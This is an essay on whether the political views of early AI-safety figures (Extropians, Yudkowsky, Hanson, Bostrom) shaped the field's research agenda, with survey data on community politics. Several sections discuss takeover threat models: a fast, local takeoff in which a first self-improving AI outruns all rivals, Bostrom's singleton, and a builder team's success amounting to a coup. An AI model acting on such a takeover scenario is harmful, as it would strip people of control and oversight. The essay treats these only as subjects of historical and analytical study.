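# How the founders' politics shaped which AI alignment problems were studied

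## What would it mean for politics to shape a research field?

Alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its designers or users intend. AI safety is the wider field that studies how to prevent serious harm from AI, including through alignment. Researchers disagree about how wide the field is. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition that includes any project aimed at reducing harm from AI. They argue that safety researchers often use a narrower definition, centred on catastrophes from future systems, and so treat algorithmic bias, breaches of privacy and the private concentration of power as peripheral.

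A small group of founders set the field's early direction: the writers who first argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic, such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky; the donors who first funded work on the problem; and the researchers who wrote the first research agendas. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, set the early technical programme, according to Harding and Kirk-Giannini. Several of the writers who first warned of catastrophe used the mailing list of the Extropians, a mostly libertarian movement of the 1990s that hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

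A libertarian favours small government, free markets and individual liberty. A liberal, in the American sense, accepts markets but also wants regulation and redistribution. "Left-leaning" is a looser term for anyone who places themselves left or centre-left on a survey scale. The early circle included many libertarians, while in later surveys the community is mostly left-leaning. Either fact might help explain which dangers the field studied, and why it gave less attention to workers or to concentration of power (a small group's lasting control over everyone else), but it is also possible that neither does.

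The field grew in roughly three periods. From about 2005 to 2013 it consisted mostly of ideas, which people worked out at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and on two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, whose readers and writers became known as the rationalist community. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, took shape in the same years, and the two groups overlapped.

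The field then mobilised. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) became the largest early funder of AI safety, mainly with money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna through their foundation, Good Ventures. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, OpenAI opened in 2015, and DeepMind set up a safety team. Since about 2022 the field has influenced national politics. ChatGPT made AI a public subject, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ended a large source of EA money, and governments held safety summits and founded safety institutes. In 2008 a few bloggers' hunches could have a large influence on what counted as a problem, but by 2024 legislators, companies and rival campaigners all had a say.

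### Three routes from politics to research

A political prior is a belief about markets, states, equality or liberty that a person held before they began thinking about AI risk. Problem choice is the decision about which questions a researcher studies or a funder supports. A prior could affect problem choice by influencing who is recruited, what seems plausible, or what gets funded.

Politics could shape a field through who joins it. Muehlhauser interviewed the sociologist Scott Frickel in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, published on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. Frickel and Neil Gross treat new lines of research as something like social movements. In their theory, a line of research is more likely to succeed when its members can offer funding and jobs, and have places where they can stay in contact with potential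 recruits. Gross later proposed that such movements can mark a whole discipline as more liberal or more conservative. A mostly libertarian mailing list would be a recruiting ground of this kind. If it supplied many of the first members, the field might take on their interests even if no one reasoned from a political premise.

Politics can influence which threat models a writer finds plausible. A threat model is an account of who or what causes a harm, and by which steps. Someone who sees governments as the main danger to liberty, and markets as self-correcting, may worry about a state monopoly on AI but expect competition to restrain a company that becomes too powerful. Someone with the opposite instincts may rank the two dangers the other way round. This is the most direct way politics can shape research, but also the hardest to observe, because it happens in private judgement and is visible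 only where people wrote down their reasons.

Money works differently because a funder can change a field without persuading anybody. If a donor pays for work on misaligned systems but not for work on wages, people who already care about misaligned systems get salaries and students, and people who care about wages go elsewhere. Money and persuasion can also push a field in different directions, for instance when libertarian writers depend on a liberal donor.

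### Undone science

Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that funders and scientists leave unfunded, incomplete or ignored, but that social movements or civil society groups often identify as worth doing (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, *Undone Science*, 2010). A question that nobody studies therefore counts as undone science only if somebody outside the field wants it answered.

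Their explanation is that science is expensive and elites set the agendas of public and private funders, so knowledge tends to rest on the assumptions and interests of privileged groups. They call this only a tendency. Funders differ, elites disagree, and some projects need no grant.

One of their cases concerns industrial chlorine. In the early 1990s Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, an advisory body to the United States and Canada, argued that regulators should treat chlorinated chemicals as dangerous as a class. Regulators and the chemical industry instead assessed chemicals one at a time and restricted each only once detailed evidence showed that it did harm. Jeff Howard, who studied the dispute through documents and 27 interviews, found that this approach led government scientists to test individual chemicals. The research that the rule seemed to promise was unfunded,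 and even with funding they could never have worked systematically through the tens of thousands of compounds, by-products and breakdown products. Meanwhile industry had spent a century developing chlorine chemistry, and alternatives that might have existed had not been developed.

The case is useful here because it does not depend on anyone hiding results. Choices about whether to study one chemical or the whole class, and about who bears the burden of proof, determined which questions looked scientific. A threat model could have a similar effect in AI safety. If the standard scenario begins with a system escaping its designers' control, researchers will not see a failure in a system that obeys its designers perfectly and makes them very powerful.

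Frickel and colleagues take three of their four cases of undone science from health and environmental science, and they leave open how far the pattern extends. They also point out that a research community may think a question isn't worth pursuing even when a social movement sees it as a gap worth filling. Calling research "undone science" therefore implies that someone should have done it.

Scholars in AI ethics, which studies present harms such as bias, surveillance and working conditions, were already doing some of the research that AI safety left out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite work on the private concentration of power from as early as 2018. So when AI safety neglected a problem, researchers in another field may have studied it. The neglect still matters, because the two fields have different funders and different access to policymakers.

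### How large are such effects in other fields?

The most detailed measurement comes from economics. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024), in *Political Language in Economics*, matched American economists to their campaign contributions and the political petitions they had signed. This gave them 2,471 authors with known leanings and about 20,000 papers. They trained a machine-learning model to predict an author's leaning from phrases in the papers and applied it to authors whose politics they could not observe. Given one left-leaning and one right-leaning author, the best version of the model correctly identified which was which about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

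They found that economists' politics varied considerably by subject. Economists in finance, macroeconomics and industrial organisation leaned further right than the average, and labour economists leaned further left. Phrases typical of right-leaning authors included "stock return" and "rent seeking", while "child care" and "minimum wage" were typical of left-leaning authors. This result bears most directly on which problems researchers choose, though it does not show whether the subjects attracted people with those politics or led people to adopt them.

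Researchers' politics also correlated with their results. Jelveh and colleagues examined 237 papers' estimates of quantities that matter for policy, such as the effect of a minimum wage on employment, and found that right-leaning authors tended to report numbers that favour less intervention. In their worked example, a standard formula puts the best top rate of income tax at 1/(1 + 1.5ε), where ε measures how strongly top earners' taxable income responds to taxation. Estimates of ε are 0.24 higher among the most right-leaning authors in that literature than among the most left-leaning, which lowers the recommended rate from 77% to 60%.

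The association between authors' politics and their findings persisted when the researchers inferred each author's politics from only the first half of that author's papers, which makes it less likely that the findings had produced the politics. It disappeared for quantities with no clear bearing on policy, as it should if politics is the reason. The researchers still claim no causal effect, and the statistical support is uneven. Across 324 variants of the analysis, 93% gave a positive association, but only 29% gave a positive one that was also statistically significant. When the researchers used only observed donations and petitions instead of the language model's inferences, they had 46 estimates left and could not distinguish the association from zero.

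One study of immigration research examined whether researchers' politics might influence their findings, but its result is disputed. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had 71 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before the analysis began, the organisers asked the 158 researchers on those teams whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams ran 1,253 models, and the results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The organisers concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the spread.

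Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalyzed the same results in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* and reached a different conclusion. After adjusting for the teams' disciplines, skills and experience, they found that pro-immigration teams reported more positive effects than anti-immigration teams. The gap was equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted estimates. Five decisions about method, such as whether to measure immigration as a stock of residents or a yearly flow, accounted for about two thirds of the gap. The earlier analysis had held such decisions constant, which in their view removed the channel through which ideology affects the results.

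Only nine of the 71 teams counted as anti-immigration, however, and before adjustment the averages hardly differed. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reran the analysis and found that the coding of disciplines had in effect excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all of which ran against the hypothesis. With those estimates restored, the effect was no longer statistically significant. In 81 of the 84 versions of the model they then tried, they could not distinguish the effect from zero, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that they made a coding error and stand by their conclusions. Even if the coding was not an error, the finding depends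 on how four teams are classified, so its effect size is not reliable enough to use elsewhere.

Even if that finding were firm, it would concern how people answer a question that someone else has set. Borjas and Breznau describe an experiment in which Norwegian researchers assessed a fictitious study with a randomly assigned conclusion. Those who saw a left-liberal conclusion rated the same research design more highly. The random assignment makes this better evidence of cause, and the result bears on how reviewers and grant-makers judge proposals. But neither finding shows what researchers would have chosen to study.

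### Why a few dozen founders prove little

The founders of AI safety number a few dozen, fewer than the teams in the immigration experiment. Among 30 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. That figure assumes the 30 people are independent, but the founders read the same blogs, argued with one another and in some cases funded one another. Their politics were also correlated with their training, age and where they lived, any of which might account for their interests. When nearly everyone in a group shares an outlook, there is also almost no one in the group to compare them with.

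An analyst also has to judge who counts as a founder, which remarks count as political and which topics count as neglected. The sample is so small that reclassifying four people could easily reverse the result.

The same political position can predict opposite research outcomes. A reader who commented on the blog post about the immigration study observed that some libertarians favour immigration because they expect it to weaken support for welfare programmes, while many left-of-centre academics hope for the opposite. Which finding counts as "pro-immigration" therefore depends on who is doing the research. Similarly, a libertarian might be the first to study concentration of power because they distrust rulers, or might ignore private concentrations of power because they trust competition. Since libertarian politics fits either choice, it can't explain why a researcher made one rather than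 the other.

### Four tests

Evidence about particular people, dates and grants can do more than a headcount. Four questions help to sort it:

- Did the belief come before the agenda? A political statement from after someone took up AI risk may be a result of the work. Jelveh and colleagues used economists' early papers to guard against the same problem.
- Do people with different politics choose differently? If libertarians and social democrats within AI safety work on the same list of problems, their politics can have had little to do with the list once they had joined.
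- Does the choice change when the politics or the funder changes? If work on a topic stops when a donor leaves, money mattered. If a researcher's politics shift and the research carries on as before, the case for plausibility weakens.
- Does a comparison group without those politics show the same gap? Academic computer scientists or government agencies with no tie to the founders might have passed over the same topics.

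The comparison group deserves the most weight because it can show that the gap would probably have existed even without the founders' politics. Timing is better at ruling out political influence than at proving it, since a belief that a founder formed after the agenda cannot have caused it, but an earlier belief may have had no effect.

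## Did the first writers' politics enter their arguments?

The people who first wrote about AI risk argued on public mailing lists and blogs, and several also stated their politics there. The record covers few people, but readers can compare what each believed about states and markets with what he later argued about AI.

### The Extropians and the transhumanist left

The Extropians were the libertarian wing of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. Their leader was the philosopher Max More, president of the Extropy Institute in California. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) lists the group's five principles. Four concern growth, self-improvement, optimism and technology. The fifth is "spontaneous order", the idea that complex institutions work best when they grow out of voluntary exchange rather than central planning. More's model was the free market,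 because he thought prices carried more information than any person or organisation could gather.

Max More drew political conclusions from this. He wrote that Extropians would resist a state that decided for them which experiments on their bodies were safe. He rejected central control by self-proclaimed experts and hoped society would move past democracy to a "polycentric" order, in which many independent agents share power and the market coordinates their plans. His reading list included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues for a society without a state.

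He was also suspicious of doomsday warnings. He opposed what he called "apocalyptic environmentalism" and expected market prices to encourage conservation without limits on growth. An Ottawa Citizen reporter who profiled him in 1995 described his answer to environmental worries as privatising the air.

Someone who held these views had no special reason to fear that a new technology would kill everyone. James Hughes, a sociologist and political opponent of the Extropians, wrote in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002) that when catastrophe came up on the Extropian mailing list, members usually treated it as easy to fix or as acceptable given the rewards. Yudkowsky objected to an earlier version of the paper. In *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002), he pointed to a debate on the list about runaway nanotechnology in which he had probably been the most worried participant. The two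 accounts are compatible, because if Yudkowsky was the most worried participant, his alarm was unusual among the libertarians around him.

More's own principles became less tied to free markets over these years. In September 1996 More, in *Re: The Extropian Principles*, told the list that he would replace spontaneous order with "self-ownership", which still included free markets. Two years later he dropped markets as a fundamental principle. More (1998), in *Re: Extropian Principles 3.0*, still thought markets were usually the best way to organise things, but he wanted the principles to be compatible with other systems, even an economy without money. More (1998), in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, then announced a version with "Open Society" in place of spontaneous order. His readers' politics seem to have changed less. Hughes reports that in a poll of the list in early 2002, 56% called themselves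 libertarian or anarchist, and another 15% chose other political visions, mostly ones with a minimal state.

Hughes represented the movement's left. In *Politics of the WTA*, Hughes (2006) wrote that he had been a card-carrying member of the Democratic Socialists of America since 1980. By 2006 he was executive director of the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), which Bostrom had organised in the late 1990s as a politically broader alternative to the Extropians. In its founding declaration, the WTA warned that a disaster or war involving advanced technology could drive intelligent life extinct, and it called for a social order in which responsible decisions could be carried out. In an accompanying FAQ, Bostrom and others proposed taxation and free public services if a society found the inequalities caused by new technology unacceptable. Max More also contributed to these documents, so the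 two camps overlapped.

Hughes posted two surveys of WTA members to answer critics who called the association socialist. The table adds up his rounded figures, so the columns do not total exactly 100%.

| Hughes's grouping | 2003 | 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Libertarians, including "European liberals" | 23% | 22% |
| Socialists, including "libertarian socialists" | 14% | 17% |
| Progressives, including greens, social democrats and US-style liberals | 21% | 21% |
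| Moderates | 7% | 8% |
| Conservatives | 4% | 2% |
| Advocates of a future political system | 8% | 10% |
| Other | 9% | 7% |
| Not political | 15% | 12% |

Socialists and progressives together outnumbered libertarians by about three to two in 2003 and by somewhat more in 2005. These ratios count European liberals as libertarians; without them, the libertarian share falls to 17% in 2003 and 15% in 2005. Neither survey shows which members cared about AI, but a young transhumanist could have picked up political ideas in places other than a libertarian mailing list.

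### Yudkowsky on regulation

In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It aimed to build "Friendly AI", a system that would remain benevolent after it became smarter than its makers and could rewrite its own code. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) devoted a chapter to policy and marked each option with a plus or a minus. He gave a minus to regulation and to "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop a technology. He gave the only plus to "selective support", which meant speeding up the technology one prefers.

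His main objection to regulation was that officials would choose the wrong rules. Every proposal he had heard would make some feature of an AI "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Such rules assume that an AI has a human urge to dominate and that its makers must restrain it. His own design was a system that would treat its programmers' statements about its goals as evidence, and could change those goals if it found that the programmers had made a mistake. He expected a committee to see these features as loopholes and close them.

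He also doubted that a court could check compliance with a law on Friendly AI. He compared such a law to one ordering programmers to write modular code, meaning code in self-contained parts. A programmer who does not understand modularity can only produce code that looks modular. He granted, however, that inspectors could easily verify some safety rules for nanotechnology, such as one requiring self-replicating devices to encrypt their blueprints.

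He argued that a review board would help only if at least one of the leading projects was less competent than the board, and that it would impose its ideas on all the other projects. He preferred to rely on the likelihood that the smartest researchers would run the most advanced projects.

Two further reasons against regulation sound more like More's principles. Yudkowsky thought that politics would replace the free exchange of ideas with the exercise of influence. He also objected on principle to anyone who says "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others", because the method fails as soon as a second person says the same. The case against regulation holds without either reason, since a social democrat would also dislike a rule that nobody can verify. The forecast that Congress would produce something "completely unworkable" is harder to separate from politics. Yudkowsky supported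 it with a general remark that technophobia had prevailed over hard numbers on clearer engineering questions, but he did not examine any actual regulator.

Yudkowsky's argument against relinquishment owes less to libertarian ideas. In 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote that "we" should give up certain technologies. Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" exists. He argued that if the United States and most other countries banned AI, computing would keep getting cheaper, and AI would come within reach of the countries that had refused, then small groups, and finally a lone hacker. He suggested worldwide nuclear disarmament as a test case. He also argued that a failed ban would drive research out of public view and toward people who cared less about safety. His argument depends on international coordination being weak, and it would hold even if every government that joined the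 ban were wise.

The same book describes a future that conflicts with More's polycentric order. Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI would probably become a "Sysop", or system operator, a single underlying authority for the whole solar system. He rejected the alternative of many independent communities, each under its own AI, for two reasons. If defence is stronger than attack, some ruling class could torture its subjects and no outsider could stop it. If attack is stronger, an aggressor will eventually conquer everyone else.

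Under the Sysop, though, people could do as they liked with what they owned until they tried to harm somebody. A footnote suggests dividing the mass of the solar system equally among the six billion people then alive and enforcing property rights after that. A libertarian who accepts a minimal state might find the arrangement familiar, but it begins with an equal division of all wealth and gives one agency a permanent monopoly on force.

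Yudkowsky also briefly addressed the worry that only the rich would benefit. He wrote that this could happen only if progress were slow, because a superintelligent Friendly AI with advanced nanotechnology would not care how much money anyone had. He therefore set inequality aside on the basis of a technical forecast, and did not claim that markets would solve it.

### A challenge from outside

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (May 2003), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued that the most dangerous AI systems would run on computers costing billions of dollars, and that the computers' owners would decide what the systems valued. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. He wanted a public movement to push elected governments into creating an agency to monitor AI development and enforce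 rules, much as governments already restrain companies that pollute or sell dangerous products. Hibbard gave himself no political label, but he appealed to democracy throughout the paper.

In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) answered that Hibbard's politics followed from a different picture of AI, and he listed six assumptions that he attributed to Hibbard and rejected. Four describe the technology: AIs are tools that amplify their users' goals, their power depends on the computing resources behind them, everyone's systems improve at about the same rate, and anyone can give an AI any values they like. The fifth is that officials can inspect a design and tell whether it is safe. The sixth, and most political, is that the public and the developers have a real conflict of interest over the AI's values, important enough to outweigh the developers' greater competence.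 Yudkowsky added that he might dismiss AI as ordinary politics if it did turn out to be governable in this way, but that this was not the kind of AI he worried about.

He took the same view of people who might use AI to seize power. He thought that anyone who wanted an AI to serve profit or military strength had failed to understand the problem, and would destroy the world by accident before they could rule it. He also thought that anyone skilled enough to control an AI's values would be unlikely to use that skill for something so petty. The first claim is about engineering, but a person with bad aims is not necessarily a bad engineer. The second is about character, and nothing in libertarianism supports it. In his principles, More warned against this kind of trust in experts.

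Later that month Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the odds. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that his case rested on the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation, and that he did not claim to know all the answers on how to regulate. He later posted a draft rule. Yudkowsky had meanwhile admitted that his own theory of Friendly AI was incomplete and not yet fully specified, so he was asking a supporter of regulation for more detail than he could give for his own private project. Either a presumption against government or a programmer's ordinary confidence in programmers would explain this double standard.

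Hibbard accused the Institute of contempt for the democratic process and said it reminded him of his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. According to Hibbard, the researcher Ben Goertzel thought a key point in the quarrel was how quickly the change would come.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

A year later Yudkowsky took up the question of what a Friendly AI should aim for. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, began with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A follows his instruction without giving him what he wants. Yudkowsky called what Fred would ask for if he knew better his "volition", and he proposed that the first superintelligence should act on the volition of humanity as a whole. It would work roughly as follows:

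1. The AI models people in enough detail to estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had spent longer growing up together.
2. It checks how reliable each estimate is. An estimate is weaker if the person's wishes are unpredictable or contradict one another, or if the person today could not follow the reasoning.
3. It looks for agreement across humanity. This isn't a simple vote, because a strong and clear preference held by 10% of people can outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%.
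4. It acts where wishes agree. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing something about, and if wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the system shuts down visibly and safely.
5. The result can rewrite the procedure, or replace it with something that is not an AI at all.

Two days after drafting the essay, Yudkowsky decided that the rules about how much agreement each act requires might not belong in the starting procedure, because they could make later reform too hard. He wrote that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

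Several of the aims he listed are about power. Programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else", and they should avoid hijacking humanity's future or giving anyone living a reason to fight over the AI's design. To test the last point, he imagined members of al-Qaeda writing a superintelligence and sincerely fearing they would get it wrong. He asked what advice he would give them, and what advice they would give him. Neither side could persuade the other to build in its own creed, but each could accept a rule that consulted everyone and looked past present errors. The programmers could stop the procedure if they disliked what it was about to do, but they could not steer it. He thought they should get no more than about three attempts, because after that critics could fairly accuse them of rerunning it until they got the result they wanted.

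The essay also contains Yudkowsky's clearest statement about his own politics. A correspondent with libertarian views objected that a majority's extrapolated wishes could coerce a minority. Yudkowsky answered that he used to be a strict libertarian who ruled out "even the smallest nonconsensual touch", but was no longer sure. He conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a procedure that permits coercion. He argued that his design was cautious because a collective procedure can later decide to give each person full control of their own life, but separate individual procedures could never merge to correct a mistake in the rules that govern them all. For the same reason, he refused to write in a bill of rights, guessing that he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

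This is the best-documented case of a founder's politics conflicting with his technical work. His libertarianism probably affected which objections he took seriously, since he spent several pages on individual consent and almost none on how to share wealth. But he put the technical work ahead of it on a point that strict libertarians care about most. The essay does not date his earlier views, so we can't tell from it whether they came before his interest in AI.

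The safeguards against a power grab work only if the builders choose to adopt them, so they restrain a competent, well-meaning team but offer no protection against the companies and governments that worried Hibbard. Yudkowsky also discouraged debate about which political side the procedure would favour. He announced that members of his mailing list would have to donate to the Institute before speculating about the procedure's results, from $10 for 48 hours of argument to $1,000 for an unlimited pass. The rule was partly a joke, but it matches the advice he later gave in "Politics is the Mind-Killer" to keep politics out of reasoning.

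### One project or many traders

In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky sorted plans by how many people have to cooperate. Some need everyone, and he considered these unworkable because a single defector can ruin them. Others need a majority, such as most of a country's voters or most of the world's governments. He thought these can work if their supporters have decades to build a movement and win over the public. A third kind needs only a local effort, with enough talent, will and money in one place to complete a specific task. Friendly AI would be a local effort if the first powerful system could protect everyone from the systems that came after it.

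The classification is not itself political. A socialist could use it, and a vaccine laboratory would count as a local effort whether a company or a government ministry ran it. The outcome depends on how much time there is, and Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff, in which AI would go from roughly human-level to far greater ability in days to months.

He argued about this at length with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, where both then wrote. They came from the same circles. Hanson had published in the Extropians' magazine in the early 1990s and had proposed "futarchy", a system in which elected representatives set a nation's goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to meet them. Futarchy reflects unusual confidence in markets, but it keeps the state, and proposing it does not make Hanson a libertarian.

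Yudkowsky argued that a system able to improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next. He pointed to human evolution, where fairly modest changes to ape brains produced a species that took over the planet. One project might therefore pull ahead of the rest of the world before anyone could react.

Hanson replied that farming and industry had each sped up growth enormously, but no single farm or factory had captured the gains, because ideas spread and producers depend on one another. He expected useful AI to consist of many parts and much accumulated knowledge, which different firms would develop and trade. A project that tried to make everything itself would fall behind those that bought from others.

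A head start matters more when projects improve faster. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate and one starts six months ahead. If ability doubles every year, the leader stays about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If ability doubles every week, the leader is 26 doublings ahead, or about 67 million times as capable. Hanson accepted that growth could become very fast, and had suggested that a future world economy might double in weeks. But he denied that one project could grow at that speed while everyone else stood still. If the followers can buy or copy the leader's improvements, the gap stays small however fast the whole economy grows.

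Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what to do. Hanson argued in 2009 that if many AIs live in one economy, people should worry less about whether the machines share human values and more about whether they obey the same laws and respect property. He had also warned during the debate that belief in a single winner encourages people to treat every rival as an enemy in a total war. Yudkowsky thought that laws and property would not protect anyone from an agent much stronger than all the others combined, since it would not need to trade with them.

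Bostrom had called the outcome they were arguing over a "singleton". In "What Is a Singleton?" (2006) he defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. A democratic world government would qualify, as would a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a global moral code that could enforce itself. He thought that life from Earth would probably form a singleton eventually.

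Bostrom argued that the idea deserved to be taken seriously because a singleton could solve coordination problems. It could prevent arms races, stop a wasteful scramble to colonise space, and block forms of competition that reward whoever sacrifices the most of what people value. He also warned that a bad singleton would have no rival to correct it. Bostrom stated no party allegiance in the paper, and the WTA documents he worked on deliberately avoided one. Supporters of world government and supporters of a minimal state could each find something to like and something to fear in his account. However, his definition puts a dictator and a friendly machine in the same category, which keeps in view the question of who controls the agency, a question Yudkowsky had set aside in his reply to Hibbard.

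### The argument for a small private team, premise by premise

Yudkowsky's case for a small private team is spread over the 2001 book, the 2004 essay and the 2008 chapter, and he never set it out as a single proof. It can be reconstructed from seven premises:

1. Cheaper computing will eventually let somebody build an AI that can improve itself. (Technical)
2. Such an AI will be disastrous unless its builders have solved a hard problem about its goals, and most builders will not have solved it. (Technical)
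3. Takeoff will be fast and local: the first such system will outrun all rivals within days or months, so its goals will decide the outcome. (Technical)
4. A small team with enough insight can get there first. (Technical)
5. No ban on building such systems would hold everywhere. (Political)
6. Governments would act badly or too late. (Political)
7. The team would use its success for everyone's benefit. (Political, with a technical part)

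Therefore a small private team should try to build safe AI before anyone else does, and people who care about the outcome should support it.

If computing did not keep making AI easier to build, a team could study the problem for decades without building anything. If an AI's goals were easy to get right, the danger of accidents would largely disappear, but somebody would still have to choose the goals, which raises Hibbard's worry about corporations and governments.

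The conclusion depends most on fast, local takeoff. In a slow takeoff, one safe AI doesn't protect anyone from the unsafe ones that other people build, so developers need common standards and a way to enforce them. Movements would have time to form and legislatures to learn. The complaint that governments act too late would also be much weaker, because whether they are late depends on how fast the technology moves. That half of the sixth premise is a technical forecast, and only the claim that governments would act *badly* is entirely political. If takeoff is fast but improvements spread between firms, the result is Hanson's economy, in which law and trade matter more than the design of any single machine.

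A small team also cannot succeed on its own if success takes enormous computing power. It can still do research and try to persuade the large projects to use it, and Yudkowsky's selective support included such persuasion. Hibbard's guess about who would own the most powerful machines has held up better, since the leading systems now come from companies that spend billions on computing.

If instead the technical premises are all true but a ban could be enforced, the safest plan is to ban the technology until somebody solves the goal problem. The ban would also have to prevent private projects to build it. Yudkowsky later called for an international treaty without giving up his view of the danger.

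If no ban would hold but governments are competent, and takeoff is still fast, the argument leads to one public project, or to one private project under close public control. It does not lead to light regulation of many firms, because the first system still determines the outcome. So the technical premises explain why the plan involves a single effort that must finish first, and the political premise explains why that effort is private. Yudkowsky gave reasons why governments would write poor rules for AI, but he said much less about why a government laboratory would be worse than a charity at building it.

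Finally, if the team cannot be trusted, its success amounts to a coup. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* was an attempt to meet this objection with a goal that gives the builders no special say. But outsiders would still need a way to confirm that the team had built what it promised. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that no court could verify whether a project met the requirements for Friendly AI, an argument that also applies to his own project.

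### Did libertarian views lead to the fear of AI?

Hanson and Yudkowsky both liked markets but disagreed about the danger of AI, which suggests that a liking for markets did not determine how people saw it. Their disagreement fits their intellectual backgrounds better. Hanson reasoned from the history of economies, and Yudkowsky from evolution and the design of minds. Two cases prove little, and Hanson's conclusion does fit an economist's confidence in trade, but people in the same milieu could evidently hold opposite threat models.

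A fast takeoff is also an awkward belief for a libertarian. The usual case for competition assumes many rivals of comparable strength, whose mistakes are small enough for others to learn from. If the first winner takes everything, its rivals can't learn from its mistakes and try again. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky treated competition itself as a danger. He reasoned that once computing became extremely plentiful, a project that skipped the safety work would finish ahead of the others, so humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred. Anyone who wanted to protect a belief in free markets had a motive to doubt this forecast. Yudkowsky accepted it, and his views on coercion moved away from strict libertarianism.

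Hughes thought the Singularity, the moment when machines become smarter than humans, appealed to libertarians because it would transform society without collective action. Yudkowsky answered that the Institute was a collective effort. He added that supporters of the Singularity were a separate group from the Extropians and included people he considered progressives.

The surveys give Hughes mixed support. In the 2002 poll of the mostly libertarian Extropian list, only 21% expected no single breakthrough that would radically reshape the future. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008) reported that almost a third of WTA members, who leaned further left, predicted abrupt and cataclysmic worldwide change by 2040. These figures are hardly comparable because the questions differed so much. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the think tank where Hughes worked, provides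 a better comparison because it asked people with different politics the same question. In its 2013 survey, according to IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, 58% of radical leftists supported singularitarianism, the movement built around the expectation of such a breakthrough, compared with 45% of everyone else. The article suggests that the revolutionary left has long been attracted to the idea of a sudden break leading to a new social order. So the same belief supposedly appeals to libertarians because it makes politics unnecessary and to revolutionaries because it resembles a revolution, and explanations this flexible can't show that either group's politics produced the belief.

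Money probably does not explain these early texts, because Peter Thiel donated to the Institute only after both the 2001 book and the 2004 essay. Who took part may have mattered more. In the early 2000s, left-leaning transhumanists asked who would benefit from new technology, but mainly in medicine. They asked whether the state should fund research and regulate its safety, and whether universal health care should cover human enhancement. In 2003 Hibbard, an outside critic, put a similar question about AI to the Singularity Institute, and the people designing Friendly AI told him that he had the wrong model of the machine.

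## What do surveys show about the field's politics?

Surveys can show how common the mailing-list writers' views on states and markets were among the people around them. The blogger Scott Alexander began surveying LessWrong readers in 2009, and volunteers have continued the surveys on and off since. Most editions of the EA Survey since 2014 have included questions about effective altruists' politics. The most direct evidence comes from *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024), which reports alignment researchers' answers to questions from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research itself.

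Most respondents in the other two survey series do no such research. In 2011, only 3.9% of LessWrong respondents worked in AI, and in 2023, 15.6% worked or studied in it. Many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare. Both groups are relevant because the field recruits from them, but their politics may differ from the founders'.

LessWrong's 2009 survey is a poor baseline, so the table starts in 2011. The 2009 survey had 166 respondents, and *Survey Results* reports that many wrote answers so unclear that the organiser had to round them off to the nearest category.

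| Survey | Respondents | Options | Left of centre | Libertarian | Right of centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LessWrong 2011 | 1,090 | Five labels, including "socialist" | Liberal 34.5%, socialist 26.6%, communist 0.5% | 32.3% | 2.8% |
| LessWrong 2012 | 1,185 | The same five, each with a definition | Liberal 36.0%, socialist 27.5%, communist 0.7% | 30.3% | 3.0% |
| LessWrong 2014 | 1,503 | "Social democratic" replaces "socialist" | Social democratic 38.9%, liberal 27.7% | 25.2% | 8% at most |
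| LessWrong 2022 | 165 | A longer list, plus a write-in "Other" | Liberal 27.3%, social democratic 16.4%, socialist 6.7% | 33.9% | 3.6% |
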